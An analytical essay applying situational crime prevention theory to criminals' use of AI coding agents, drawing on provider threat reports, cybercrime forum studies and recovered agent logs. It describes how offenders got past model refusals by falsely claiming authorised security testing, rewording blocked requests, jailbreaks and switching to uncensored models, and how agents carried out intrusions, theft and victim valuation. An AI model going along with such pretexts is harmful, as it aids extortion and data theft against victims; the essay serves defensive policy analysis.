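# Situational crime prevention and the misuse of AI coding agents

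## Crime opportunity and AI coding agents

Situational crime prevention reduces crime by changing the settings in which people commit it. It changes things like locks, shop layouts, ticket machines, telephone systems and house rules, whereas most crime policy punishes offenders, treats them, or tries to improve the conditions they grow up in. The approach came out of the Home Office, the British interior ministry, whose researchers studied how to reform offenders in the 1960s and 1970s and found little to recommend. They noticed that whether a boy ran away or offended again while living in a probation hostel or training school seemed to depend more on how the staff ran the place than on his personality or background. Ronald Clarke, one of those researchers, and his colleagues reasoned that if changing how a hostel was run could prevent misconduct, changing other settings might prevent ordinary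 crime. *Situational Crime Prevention* (Clarke, 1997) recounts this history.

Much of the work of situational crime prevention falls to organisations that do not see themselves as crime fighters, such as schools, pubs, transit systems and phone companies. This now includes companies that run AI models, because people use AI coding agents for hacking, data theft, extortion and fraud. The companies can do little about who wants to commit these crimes, but they have more influence over how easy the crimes are to commit.

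### What a coding agent is, and how people reach one

A coding agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop, so it can write code, run it, read the results and carry on by itself. With a chatbot, the user has to copy out the code, run it and, if it fails, work out why and go back with the error message. An agent's tools usually include a command line (a text window for controlling a computer) and the user's files, and often a web browser. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best-known agents. A user can give one a goal, such as finding out why a website keeps crashing, and come back later to a working fix.

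A coding agent can save an offender more labour and skill than a chatbot can. A chatbot can give advice about breaking into a network, but the person still has to do the breaking in, whereas an agent can carry out some of the steps. Many of those steps look like honest work, because a security tester probing her employer's server may need the same commands as a thief probing somebody else's. The drawback for the offender is that the agent sends the model the result of each step, so whoever runs the model receives a much fuller picture of the job than a single question to a chatbot would give.

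The model seldom runs on the user's own computer. The program there sends each step over the internet to a data centre, where a provider does the computing. A provider is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that runs an AI model and sells or gives access to it.

People reach a provider's model by several routes, which differ in how much the provider learns about the user. A subscriber pays monthly and signs in to an account, usually linked to an email address and a payment card. A developer buys access through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, and uses a key to get in. The key is a long string of characters that works for whoever holds it, so it is worth stealing. Other users come through a third party, such as a cloud platform, a code editor with a built-in agent, or a reseller. The provider may then see only the third party's account, with many people's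 requests mixed together.

People can also use a model without a provider. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, and run the model on their own machines. They need no account, and the developer cannot see their requests or cut them off.

### What a crime needs

Routine activity theory, proposed by the American sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson in 1979, explains what has to come together for a crime to happen, whereas most theories of crime try to explain why some people become offenders. It holds that a crime requires a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all at the same time and place. The guardian is usually an ordinary person, such as a neighbour or co-worker, rather than a police officer, since the mere presence of another person puts many thieves off.

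In 1960, a television in a suburban house was heavy, and there was a fair chance that somebody was home during the day. Over the next decade, more women took paid jobs, more people lived alone, and televisions became light enough to carry to a car. Burglary could rise without any increase in the number of burglars, and Cohen and Felson argued that changes of this kind largely explained its rise in the United States between 1960 and 1970. Felson and Clarke (1998), in *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, go further and call the weight of the smallest television on sale the best predictor of a year's burglary rate. Many other things changed over the same period, so this correlation does not prove much about televisions, but it fits the general claim that the supply of easy targets matters.

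Later work added three kinds of controller to the theory, people who can stop a crime by acting on one of its elements. A handler has personal influence over the offender, as a parent or close friend does. A guardian protects the target. A place manager runs the setting and can make its rules. Clarke's examples include shop assistants, hotel doormen, park keepers and car park attendants. In the television example, the handler might be the burglar's mother, the guardian the neighbour at the window, and the place manager the caretaker of an apartment block. Offenders seem to notice whether a manager is there. According to Felson and Clarke, drug sellers in the United States look for apartment buildings with no manager on site.

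A provider is an unusual place manager. It runs the setting where an offender prepares a computer crime, and often part of the setting where he commits it, but it usually has no connection with the victim. The victim's own security staff are the guardians. Handlers may be scarce, because a person working alone at a keyboard can hide what he is doing from people who know him. Criminologists disagree about how well a theory built on people meeting in physical places applies to networks, but its division of roles is useful even if its assumptions about place don't hold.

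Clarke proposed one more element, the crime facilitator, which is a tool or service that makes an offence easier to commit, such as a car, a credit card or a gun. A coding agent can be a facilitator. A gun manufacturer loses control of a gun when it is sold, but the provider of a coding agent computes the answer to every request and can cut off a customer in the middle of a job. Only open-weight models resemble guns in this respect, because their developers lose control of them once the weights are released.

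### How offenders decide

Routine activity theory takes the offender's motive as given. The rational choice perspective, which Clarke developed with the criminologist Derek Cornish, concerns how a motivated person then decides what to do. It treats crime as a way to get something, such as money, status or excitement, and assumes that offenders weigh the expected gain against the effort and risk. Their rationality is limited, because they decide in a hurry, with poor information, and attend mostly to what is in front of them. In interviews Clarke cites, offenders cared much more about the immediate chance of arrest than about the length of the sentence.

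The theory separates two kinds of decision. Over months or years, a person decides whether to take up a kind of crime, continue it, or give it up. Choosing a particular target and method takes less time and depends on the immediate circumstances. Situational measures mostly aim at this second decision, so their designers insist on being specific about the offence. A joyrider wants a car with good acceleration, while a thief who strips cars for parts may prefer an older model, so a measure that stops the joyrider may not stop the thief. "AI-enabled cybercrime" is far too broad a category by this standard. A gang extorting hospitals and a man writing fake dating profiles need different things from an agent and would run into different obstacles.

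Offenders' beliefs about safeguards also matter. When manufacturers began to fit car radios with security codes, which made a stolen radio useless without its number, thieves kept stealing them because they could not always tell which radios had codes. A small blinking light on the radio solved this problem. Providers who hide their safeguards to make them harder to get around may lose some of the deterrent effect.

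There is some direct evidence that offenders weigh reward, effort and risk when they think about AI tools. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, analysed 163 conversations from 21 cybercrime forums, held between January and July 2025. The participants were curious about misusing legal AI products and about tools built for crime, but they doubted whether the tools worked well and worried about how using them would affect their business models and their operational security (their ability to avoid exposure). Forum talk is a poor guide to what people do, though, and these conversations are more than a year old. Agents have improved a great deal since, so the doubts about quality are probably more out of date than the worries about exposure.

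### Five strategies and 25 techniques

Clarke defines situational prevention as measures that target a highly specific form of crime, change its immediate setting as systematically and permanently as possible, and make the crime look harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable to a wide range of offenders. His first classification, from 1992, listed twelve techniques for increasing effort, increasing risk and reducing reward. The 1997 version had sixteen because he and the Australian criminologist Ross Homel had added the removal of excuses, in response to offences like tax evasion and drunk driving, which ordinary people commit while telling themselves that these aren't really crimes.

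The fifth strategy, reducing provocations, came from an objection by the psychologist Richard Wortley. He argued that settings can create a motive for crime as well as offer opportunities to people already looking for them. A crowded pub, a hostile prison wing or a boss who wants the books altered can all do this. In *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, Cornish and Clarke (2003) partly accepted the objection and added the strategy, bringing the total to 25 techniques, five under each strategy. They doubted that it would matter much outside special environments such as prisons, since in their view the more serious and persistent offenders tend to arrive ready to offend.

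Their reply sorts offenders into three rough types. Predatory offenders already intend to commit a crime and have few scruples. Mundane offenders have scruples and need an excuse. Provoked offenders would not have offended if the setting had not pushed them to. An extortion gang using a coding agent is predatory, and probably only more effort, more risk or less reward would deter it. A student who pokes around in his university's network and calls it practice is closer to the mundane type, and a clear rule at the right moment might stop him. Provocation has little to do with either case, so techniques for reducing it, such as separating rival football fans, can be left aside.

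The table lists the techniques relevant to coding agents, with everyday examples from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*. The last column shows how each technique applies to AI.

| Strategy | Technique | Everyday example | Counterpart for coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort | Target hardening | Steering column locks | Fixing flaws in software before thieves use them |
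| More effort | Controlling access | Entry phones | Identity or payment checks at sign-up |
| More effort | Controlling tools | Limits on spray paint sales to juveniles | Restricting a model's hacking ability |
| More risk | Reducing anonymity | Taxi driver IDs | Tying accounts to verified people |
| More risk | Using place managers | Two clerks in a convenience store | Provider staff who investigate misuse |
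| More risk | Strengthening formal surveillance | Burglar alarms | Automated checks on requests |
| Less reward | Disrupting markets | Monitoring pawn shops | Acting against the resale of stolen accounts |
| Less reward | Denying benefits | Ink tags on clothing | Cancelling a stolen key so that it is worthless |
| Fewer excuses | Setting rules | Rental agreements | Usage policies |
| Fewer excuses | Alerting conscience | "Shoplifting is stealing" signs | Warnings during a session |

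Controlling tools is what a provider is best placed to do. The Center gives examples of altering the tool itself ("smart" guns), disabling it after it is stolen (phones), and restricting who can buy it (spray paint). A provider can do the equivalent of all three from its own data centre.

The nearest precedent is probably the telephone, another general-purpose service that a company operates remotely and that offenders use alongside everybody else. Hustlers at the Port Authority Bus Terminal in Manhattan sold illicit long-distance calls from the pay phones, a fraud worth millions of dollars. Reprogramming the phones to block access to the toll lines eliminated the fraud, but it also removed that capability for every other user. In New Jersey, the introduction of Caller-ID, which left the service intact but made callers easier to identify, cut obscene and annoying calls by about 25 percent.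 The toll fraud depended on a single function that few honest callers needed at a pay phone, whereas hacking with a coding agent does not usually depend on anything so easy to isolate.

Clarke reports that situational measures often cut the crime they target by more than half, though they seldom eliminate it. They have also worked against determined people: airline hijackings fell from about 70 a year to about 15, partly because most major airports began screening passengers and baggage in the early 1970s. But his book is a collection of successes, and very little of this evidence concerns computers. The Dutch research institute NSCR's *What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?* (2021) looked for cybercrime studies that measured offending before and after a measure and had a proper comparison group. Only experiments with warning banners qualified. There is therefore little basis for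 applying percentages from car parks and bus stations to AI accounts.

Displacement occurs when offenders respond to a preventive measure by changing their target, method, tool, place or time. Diffusion of benefits is a fall in crime beyond what the measure directly protects, as when thefts also dropped in a university car park that a new security camera did not cover well. How much of each to expect is an empirical question, and it is especially pressing when a blocked user may be able to switch to another provider or an open-weight model.

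### Four levers

Account friction means checks and other obstacles to getting or keeping an account, such as identity, phone or payment verification. It mainly increases the effort an offender needs, and it also increases their risk when the checks tie the account to a real person.

Usage monitoring means examining requests, outputs and account behaviour for signs of misuse. It increases the risk to offenders, as long as somebody acts on the findings.

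Capability gating varies how much of a model's ability a user can access, depending on the request or who is asking. It increases the effort needed to commit a crime by controlling access to the tool.

Target hardening means making offenders' targets harder to attack. It also increases the effort required of offenders, but the work falls largely on software makers and potential victim organisations, with providers in a supporting role.

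Account friction, monitoring and gating burden honest customers, presumably the great majority. Long before AI, critics on the American right complained that situational prevention punishes the law-abiding by reducing their freedom and privacy. The complaint has some merit when a provider reads a security researcher's work or refuses to help with it. Target hardening mostly avoids this problem, and it is the only one of the four measures that still hinders an offender who runs a downloaded model at home.

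## What the record of misuse shows

How much effort each of the four levers deserves depends on who the offenders are, what they want from a coding agent and how much it helps them. Police records and crime surveys are little help here because victims of an intrusion can seldom tell whether the intruder used an AI model. Researchers have instead relied on providers' data on banned accounts, discussions of AI tools on cybercrime forums, and agent logs that security firms sometimes recover from the computers where the agents ran.

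These records lead to different conclusions on two questions that matter for prevention. The first is how much more an offender can do with AI than without it (uplift), and especially whether an agent can turn a novice into a competent hacker. The second is whether offenders find a model's refusals a real obstacle.

### Accounts that Anthropic banned

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes Claude. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its usage policy on hacking. Automated checks and the company's investigators had found these accounts. The study leaves out other banned accounts whose activity Anthropic did not know in enough detail to classify. The team summarised what each user had done and matched the summary against ATT&CK, a public catalogue of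 attackers' techniques kept by the American non-profit MITRE. This produced 13,873 observations, with a median of 16 techniques per account.

Four in five of these users worked through Claude Code. That share is probably higher than in misuse as a whole, because Anthropic selected accounts whose activity it could see in detail, which favours agents over chatbots. The study also leaves out accounts that broke only the rules on fraud, so it is of little use for understanding scams.

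Of the 832 users, 574 (69 percent) used the model to develop capabilities, the catalogue's term for preparing tools before an attack. These tools were nearly always malicious software. About 65 percent of users wanted help disguising code or files. Only 54 (6.5 percent) had the model help them move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 averaged 56.4 on Anthropic's risk score, which runs from 0 to 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. No other technique was as good a marker of a high score.

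Anthropic's score adds three parts: how threatening the user appears, how much the model contributed to the harm he asked for, and how much damage the activity caused or could have caused. The usual formula in security multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so somebody who builds working malware but has no known victim scores zero. He still scores when the parts are added, which suits a company that wants to catch him before he finds a victim, but it means that a high score is not evidence of a victim. The scoring method also partly explains the result for movement inside networks, because counting potential damage tends to rank an intruder who is already inside above somebody still writing his tools.

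The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Over the same period, use of the model to prepare tools fell by 12 percent, while its use to look up accounts on a victim's system, which generally happens after a break-in, rose by 8.9 percent. Guru and colleagues read this as a drift from preparation towards live attacks. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, but it could explain a good deal of it. In August 2025, about the middle of the study year, Anthropic announced that it was building a new classifier (an automated check that labels requests or outputs) for attacks run live through an agent. The classifier would probably have caught more of these attacks in the second half even if offenders had not changed their behaviour.

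Anthropic also rated each user's technical skill and found that it was only weakly related to risk. The correlation between skill and the rest of the risk score was 0.28, so skill accounts for roughly 8 percent of the variation in that score. The company concludes that the riskiest users are those who get the model to do hands-on work inside a network, whatever their own ability. But it had to judge ability largely from the account's activity, where the user's competence is hard to separate from the model's. The score also measures how worrying the use was, so a beginner who uses an agent to attack a hospital and fails may score as high as an expert who gets in. Skill could therefore still strongly affect whether an attack succeeds.

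### Cases from August 2025 to September 2026

Anthropic's case reports describe the worst of these users in more detail. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. He gave the agent a standing file of instructions that falsely described the work as authorised security testing. The agent looked for weak points, collected passwords, copied files and analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand. Instead of encrypting the victims' systems, he threatened to publish their data. Most of his ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. The report does not mention any payments.

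The same report also describes how North Korean workers used Claude to win and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences, earning money for the regime. They seemed unable to do basic technical work or write a professional message without it. This is probably the clearest case of uplift in any of Anthropic's reports, and it involves no hacking. The workers asked for web pages and ordinary code, which a model has no reason to refuse.

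In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by what it believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group manipulated Claude Code into trying to break into about thirty technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. The group received the maximum risk score of 100 in the 832-account study, although it used only 30 of the catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users each used. Guru and colleagues attribute the higher score to the software the group built around the model, which let the model carry out successive stages of an attack with little human involvement.

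By the following autumn this way of working had spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and had agents rebuild its malware whenever security products began to detect it. Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, targeted roughly fifty organisations and ran several lines of work in parallel. Extortion crews stole customer data from software companies, in some cases within hours of gaining access. A French-speaking political activist, working alone with stolen access keys, went after 42 targets linked to European politics and breached at least 14. He then built a search engine that let anyone look up supporters of the movement he opposed.

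Anthropic concludes from these cases that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The activist's case supports this best, although it doesn't establish how skilled he was beforehand. The other cases support it less well, since the Russian group has long experience, and one of the Chinese students had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic presents the cases as its most notable and novel ones and warns that they are not typical, so they cannot show how common such operations are. They do show that a few people can now run many intrusions at once, and that the methods were mostly familiar, such as stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and phishing (tricking people into handing over their logins). Anthropic says the economics of attacks have changed because the labour has become cheap.

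None of the hacking operations that Anthropic found used its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The company credits the extra safeguards on those models. That may be right, but Anthropic would also have found none if it had failed to detect the misuse.

### What people write on cybercrime forums

An AI provider sees only the misuse it detects among its own customers. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) instead looks at what offenders and would-be offenders tell each other. Its title names two possible futures. In the "stand-alone complex", a lone criminal buys software that does the work of a gang and automates most of the business. In "vibercrime", chatbots make it easier to start out in cybercrime, but the business otherwise stays the same.

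The researchers searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, for threads that mentioned AI. They kept the 97,895 that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. They used software to sort these by topic and read about 3,200 closely, and one of them read at least 20,000 more discussions. A language model had selected most of the 3,200 as being about AI-assisted coding, and the researchers found that these alone gave a misleading picture. Coding was a minor subject in the random samples, and the model had classified 97 percent of all the threads as being about something else.

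Most people who reported getting useful help with code could already program. They knew what to ask for and could spot mistakes, and their successes came mainly from day jobs and hobby projects. Beginners did better with the ready-made scripts that already circulate on forums. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability, and almost no discussion of agents running the logistics of a criminal business. AI had caught on in work that was already automated and poorly paid, such as filling junk websites to earn advertising money, running social media bots, and carrying out some romance scams.

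Hughes and colleagues also found that refusals got in people's way. After late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, were getting harder to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some turned to open-weight models, which were slower and of lower quality. Models sold specifically to criminals also disappointed them, and the apparent makers of one admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. Hughes and colleagues are severe critics of the AI industry and acknowledge that it may seem odd for them to credit its safeguards, but they see compelling evidence that refusals add friction for novices working at scale. They do not think that refusals can stop a motivated attacker.

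All of this evidence comes from forums that anyone can join. Invite-only groups and established gangs are missing, and people with a profitable method have good reason to keep it to themselves. The researchers reply that if agents were making a real difference, a trade in add-on tools and guides would have grown up around them, as it has around earlier criminal services, and they found no sign of one. This is their best argument, but they also observed that when forum members asked for automated bots, others generally told them to use the AI companies' products directly, because those could already do much of the job. Few people will pay for an add-on if the standard product is good enough, so one would expect no such market whether agents were useless to criminals or very useful.

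### Logs from offenders' own computers

Coding agents usually log every instruction and command on the machine where they run. The fullest published record of a single offender is *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, released in June 2026 by the security research group OALABS. An intruder had taken over a server belonging to an acquaintance of the group and was running a stolen copy of a software developer's Claude Code on it, along with OpenAI's Codex to a lesser extent. The owner copied the intruder's working directory before cleaning up the machine. The directory held logs of more than 1,000 sessions, with evidence that the intruder had breached at least 14 companies.

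The intruder had little expertise. He often gave instructions as vague as "recon this" and left the agent to find exposed systems, write the code to get in and gather the data. He also asked it to help with his CV, which contained his full name and education history. In more than 1,000 sessions, there were nine policy blocks from Claude and one from Codex. He described everything as authorised security testing, and when he was blocked, he usually got what he wanted by rewording the request. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), most of the blocks came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data, which a hired tester would have little reason to ask. He eventually got a list of suggestions, but there is no confirmation in the logs that he earned anything.

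This case involves only one man, and we know about him because he was careless. The models he used were already a generation old when OALABS wrote about them. Still, the case is hard to reconcile with the claim that novices gain little, since he probably could not have broken into 14 companies without them.

Cisco's threat research group, Talos, has collected logs from many more people. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompt histories from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) and Gemini, Google's model. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had accidentally exposed these files online. Some people used the agents to write malicious software, and some to expand criminal operations they already ran. Others looked for security flaws to report for a reward, and at least one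 of them seems to have been entirely legitimate.

Biasini reports that safeguards gave little protection. Most offenders told the model that they were allowed to do the work. One switched to an uncensored model after his original model kept refusing, and the new one helped him find flaws in a series of apps and, in at least one case, copy a database of more than 1,300 users. Another built a tool for knocking websites offline and got a refusal only after it was finished. But the individual cases are more mixed than the summary. When apparent beginners asked the model to test a company's systems, it often demanded proof of permission first. In a set of 64 sessions from a Portuguese-speaking tester, the model refused to run a ready-made exploit against a live website or build a form for stealing passwords, but in other sessions it accepted the user's unsupported claim to own the site.

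Talos's findings on skill are closer to those of the forum researchers than to Anthropic's. Beginners got working programs that did little and that they could not improve. The Portuguese-speaking tester had the agent try about 1.9 million passwords against a website without one successful login. A man who knew the bulk email business well but could not program built a large mailing platform by telling the agent what he wanted, but its email authentication was broken throughout the recorded period. A French-speaking operator with moderate skills did better. He had the agent turn published research on a known flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords and keys, which collected material from 54 targets out of a list of 9,180 hosts. The most capable users got much more out of the same tools.

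These are case studies, so they cannot show how often refusals fail or how many novices make no progress. They also leave out people who guard their files well, who are probably the more competent offenders.

### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement comes from timing. The forum sample covers the three years to December 2025, and coding agents barely existed for most of that period. Dupont and colleagues, whose smaller forum study found similar doubts about AI tools, stopped collecting data in July 2025. The novice's sessions date from February 2026 onwards, and Anthropic's September report covers the months after the forum sample ends. Hughes and colleagues rely partly on a trial from early 2025 in which AI tools made software developers 19 percent slower. That trial is a poor guide to agents that now finish a day's programming by themselves, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge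 that a major change could come in 2026. Repeating their study on this year's threads would help show how much of the disagreement is due to timing.

Selection explains more of it, because people enter each record for different reasons. Someone who gives up after his first refusal will leave hardly any logs, and Anthropic may never know enough about him to include him in a study, but he may well go to a forum to complain or ask for a jailbreak. Someone whose requests go through has no reason to ask for help, but his sessions pile up on his hard drive and in the provider's records. Refusals therefore probably look more effective in the forums than they are, and less effective in the logs.

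The two findings about refusals may concern different tricks. The jailbreaks that forum members share are prompts that work for anyone, and once they circulate, the provider can find and block them. The people in the recovered logs mostly lied about a particular job. A provider cannot block the claim that a test is authorised without also blocking the many security professionals who make it truthfully. On this reading, providers have become fairly good at suppressing shared jailbreaks but are still bad at checking individual users' claims. The forum evidence is then a reason to keep refusing openly criminal requests, and the logs are a reason to check some of what users say about themselves.

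The dispute over uplift is harder to settle, since the two sides define it differently. Anthropic asks whether an operation gains in speed, scale or depth. Hughes and colleagues ask whether cybercrime has become a different business, with more people entering it or new ways of making money. A criminal could do a week's work in an afternoon without the business as a whole changing much. The two definitions reflect a disagreement about what holds offenders back. The forum researchers argue that technical skill was never the main constraint, because a beginner could already buy or copy whatever he needed, and that the hard parts were administration, customers and getting the money out. Anthropic argues that skilled labour was the constraint, and that removing that constraint makes it worthwhile to attack targets that were previously too much trouble.

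Both accounts could be right for different offences. Fraud and website-flooding services have run on ready-made tools for years. Breaking into an unfamiliar company network is less standardised, and most of the striking cases of uplift involve this kind of attack. Interests may also explain some of the disagreement. Hughes and colleagues point out that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend, and the same suspicion can reasonably extend to a provider that sells AI for defence. The forum researchers begin from a strong dislike of AI hype, which may have affected what they counted as a credible success. None of these researchers compared offenders who used AI with matched offenders who didn't, so any figure for the size of the uplift would be a guess.

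### Conclusions that hold in every record

Offenders mostly use the same commercial products as everybody else. Hughes and colleagues found this on the forums, where members had largely lost interest in models made for crime, and the Talos logs came mostly from well-known commercial agents. Anthropic's data cannot be used to test this because it covers only Claude users, but the company did find criminals stealing and reselling access to Claude, which would make little sense if they had something better. As long as this continues, providers can act as place managers. Some offenders have instead moved to uncensored models, and the Talos case shows that doing so can benefit them.

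Agents mainly save offenders labour on tasks people already know how to do. Anthropic's banned users wanted programming help more than anything else, forum members used chatbots in place of web searches and cheat sheets, and the French-speaking operator in the Talos logs relied on published research. The Chinese-speaking group did find previously unknown flaws in security products, but it had training and ran a research programme for the purpose. Most offenders benefit from the speed, which puts pressure on organisations that are slow to fix known flaws.

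Refusals slow some people down but rarely stop anyone persistent. No record contradicts this, including the Talos logs, in which several beginners had to argue for what they wanted and did not always get it. Refusals seem to work best when a request has no legitimate purpose, such as asking how to make money from stolen files, and worst when an honest security tester might ask for the same thing.

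Turning access into money still seems to depend on the person rather than the agent. Anthropic found that people chose the targets and handled the moneymaking even when agents did nearly everything else, and the forum researchers regard moneymaking as the difficult part of cybercrime. The extortionist of August 2025 did delegate some of it, because his agent worked out what his victims could afford. But when a novice broke into 14 companies, his agent wrote a report titled "Goldmine" that ranked the victims by how much their data might fetch, and there is no evidence that he collected any of that money.

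## The steps of an AI-assisted intrusion and where a provider can intervene

The novice who broke into 14 companies completed every stage of an extortion except the last. Writing the crime out as a sequence of steps, which criminologists call a crime script, helps show where a safeguard might have stopped him.

### Crime scripts

Cornish introduced the term in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994). He borrowed it from cognitive scientists, who used "script" for the knowledge that gets people through familiar situations. Their favourite example was a restaurant, where a customer enters, waits for a table, reads the menu, orders, eats, pays and leaves without thinking much about the sequence. Cornish argued that experienced offenders rely on similar routines. Even a mugging, which may look like one impulsive act, usually involves preparation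 and further work afterwards.

He proposed a general template of nine scenes for finding these steps. *Understanding eWhoring* (2019) lists the scenes and applies them to an online fraud involving sexual images. For a mugging on an underground train, they would roughly be preparation, entry to the station, a pre-condition (waiting for the right moment), three "instrumental" scenes (choosing somebody, closing in and striking), "doing" the crime (taking the wallet), a post-condition (getting away) and exit.

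The template is useful mainly because it exposes gaps in what analysts know about a crime. Cornish noticed that police working on professional car theft concentrated on how thieves disguised the cars, since that helped with detection, and collected less information that would help prevent the thefts. Each scene an analyst fills in is a possible place for a preventive measure, and an offender who gets past one measure may fail at the next. Cornish also recommended studying failed attempts, because they show where a script tends to break down. Providers have many records of failed attempts in the sessions that users abandoned after a refusal.

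He warned against writing scripts too broadly. Theft includes robbery, robbery includes robbery from the person, and that includes mugging on the underground, but only a script for the last is specific enough to guide prevention.

Ekblom and Gill (2015), in *Rewriting the Script*, argue that the script concept Cornish imported was unclear and is too narrow for the research now done in its name. This matters less if a script is only a way of organising information, which is mainly how Cornish used it. He set aside the question of how offenders' minds store their routines. Coding agents complicate that question because part of the script may not be in anybody's head. The Russian espionage group described earlier kept its routines in files of instructions for the agent, and its members stepped in mainly to revise those files. Because an agent sends the model the instructions it is following,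 a provider may be able to read a script that a criminologist would have to piece together from interviews.

### From AI access to extortion

Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several groups of criminals it suspects of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's term for people it catches abusing AI.) Each group had its own tools and habits, but their operations followed the same steps. They collected passwords and access keys, tested which ones worked, used a working one to reach more of the victim's systems, copied data out and stored it, created new logins so they could return, and then looked for ways to make money.

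One French-speaking affiliate ran a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys that developers had left inside. Another affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In one intrusion, a single stolen developer credential led to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Thieves took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to pressure the company into paying.

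Anthropic's outline begins with the search for credentials. The cyber kill chain, a list of attack stages that security teams have long used, starts at a similar point with reconnaissance, which means studying the target. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019) treats the kill chain as a ready-made crime script. Cornish's template also covers what the offender had to arrange beforehand, which here includes access to an AI model. The table adds that step at the top and separates the ransom demand from the payment at the bottom. The steps come from Anthropic's account, while the entries on guardians and levers are inferences from routine activity theory.

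| Step | Offender's need | Target | Missing guardian | What the provider can see | Levers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting AI access | An account or key that doesn't lead back to him | The provider's service, or a customer's key | A customer who notices strangers using its key | Sign-up and payment details; changes in how a key behaves | Account friction, monitoring |
| Finding credentials | Passwords and keys that still work | Apps, public code, employees | Developers who check what they publish; staff who question a strange caller | Requests to build or run bulk searches | Monitoring, gating, hardening |
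| Entry | One credential that gets him in | A company's network or cloud account | Security staff who query an odd login | Commands and replies, but not whether he has permission | Monitoring, gating, hardening |
| Expanding access | More powerful logins | Internal systems, and those of the victim's customers | Staff who watch activity inside the network | The fullest record of any step | Monitoring, gating, hardening |
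| Theft | A way to find valuable records and copy them | Customer databases | Anyone who watches for large outgoing transfers | Searching and copying done by the agent | Monitoring, hardening |
| Storing data and keeping access | Storage, and a way back in | The victim's accounts | Staff who check for unfamiliar logins | Requests to create logins or sort files | Monitoring, hardening |
| Extortion | A believable threat | The victim's managers | Police or advisers who can step in quickly | Ransom notes or valuations, if he asks the model for them | Gating, to a small extent |
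| Cashing out | A buyer, or a payment he can spend | The victim's money; the market for stolen data | Payment firms, currency exchanges, police | Usually nothing | None |

The provider can see the most in the middle of the crime script, when an agent is working inside a network and the model receives the result of each command. The provider may then know more about the intrusion than the victim does, but it still can't tell from the commands alone whether the user has permission. Innocent explanations become less plausible as the work continues, since few clients would pay a tester to copy a terabyte of their customers' records. By then much of the harm has happened, but intervening earlier would obstruct more honest users.

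The best compromise is probably to intervene when the intruder expands his access. This activity also best distinguished the high-risk accounts in the study by Guru and colleagues. But if an intruder can go from one credential to full control in three hours, staff who read an alert the next morning will be too late, and only an automatic response could interrupt him.

The provider sees almost nothing of the last steps, because negotiation, payment and laundering take place between people, on services it doesn't run. It may detect part of the business side. The French-speaking affiliate, for example, used a stolen AI key to keep developing an online shop for stolen card records, but the sales happened elsewhere. Police have better access to these steps. According to ThreatRoundup's *Cyble Sorts the Real ShinyHunters From the Copycats* (2026), the site on which the collective listed its victims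 went offline after arrests in autumn 2026, though the security company Cyble believes that the real group opened a new one on 23 November.

The steps also form a loop, because the affiliates stole AI keys from companies they had broken into and used them to prepare later attacks.

A single script for several affiliates is less specific than Cornish would have wanted. If app developers stopped leaving keys in their products, the man who searched 1.8 million apps would lose much of his supply, but the affiliate who got into a software company through a flaw in its website would barely be affected. The table is good enough for deciding where to look, but a provider designing a measure would need a separate script for each affiliate. In all of these scripts the offender is a person and the agent is his tool. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) and *Pressure, Context, and Machine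 Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) apply the same theories to a different problem, models that break rules themselves.

### What role the provider plays

Routine activity theory offers three possible roles for a provider, and they imply different duties.

A guardian protects a particular target. To be a victim's guardian, a provider would have to know who the victim was, recognise what was abnormal in the victim's network and warn the victim in time. Anthropic did contact victims of GTG-50014, but a provider sees most of the organisations its users attack only through the agent's commands. Making the provider their guardian would also make it less clear what their own security staff are responsible for. The exception is a company whose AI key is stolen, because the company is the provider's own customer and the provider is well placed to notice that somebody else is using the key.

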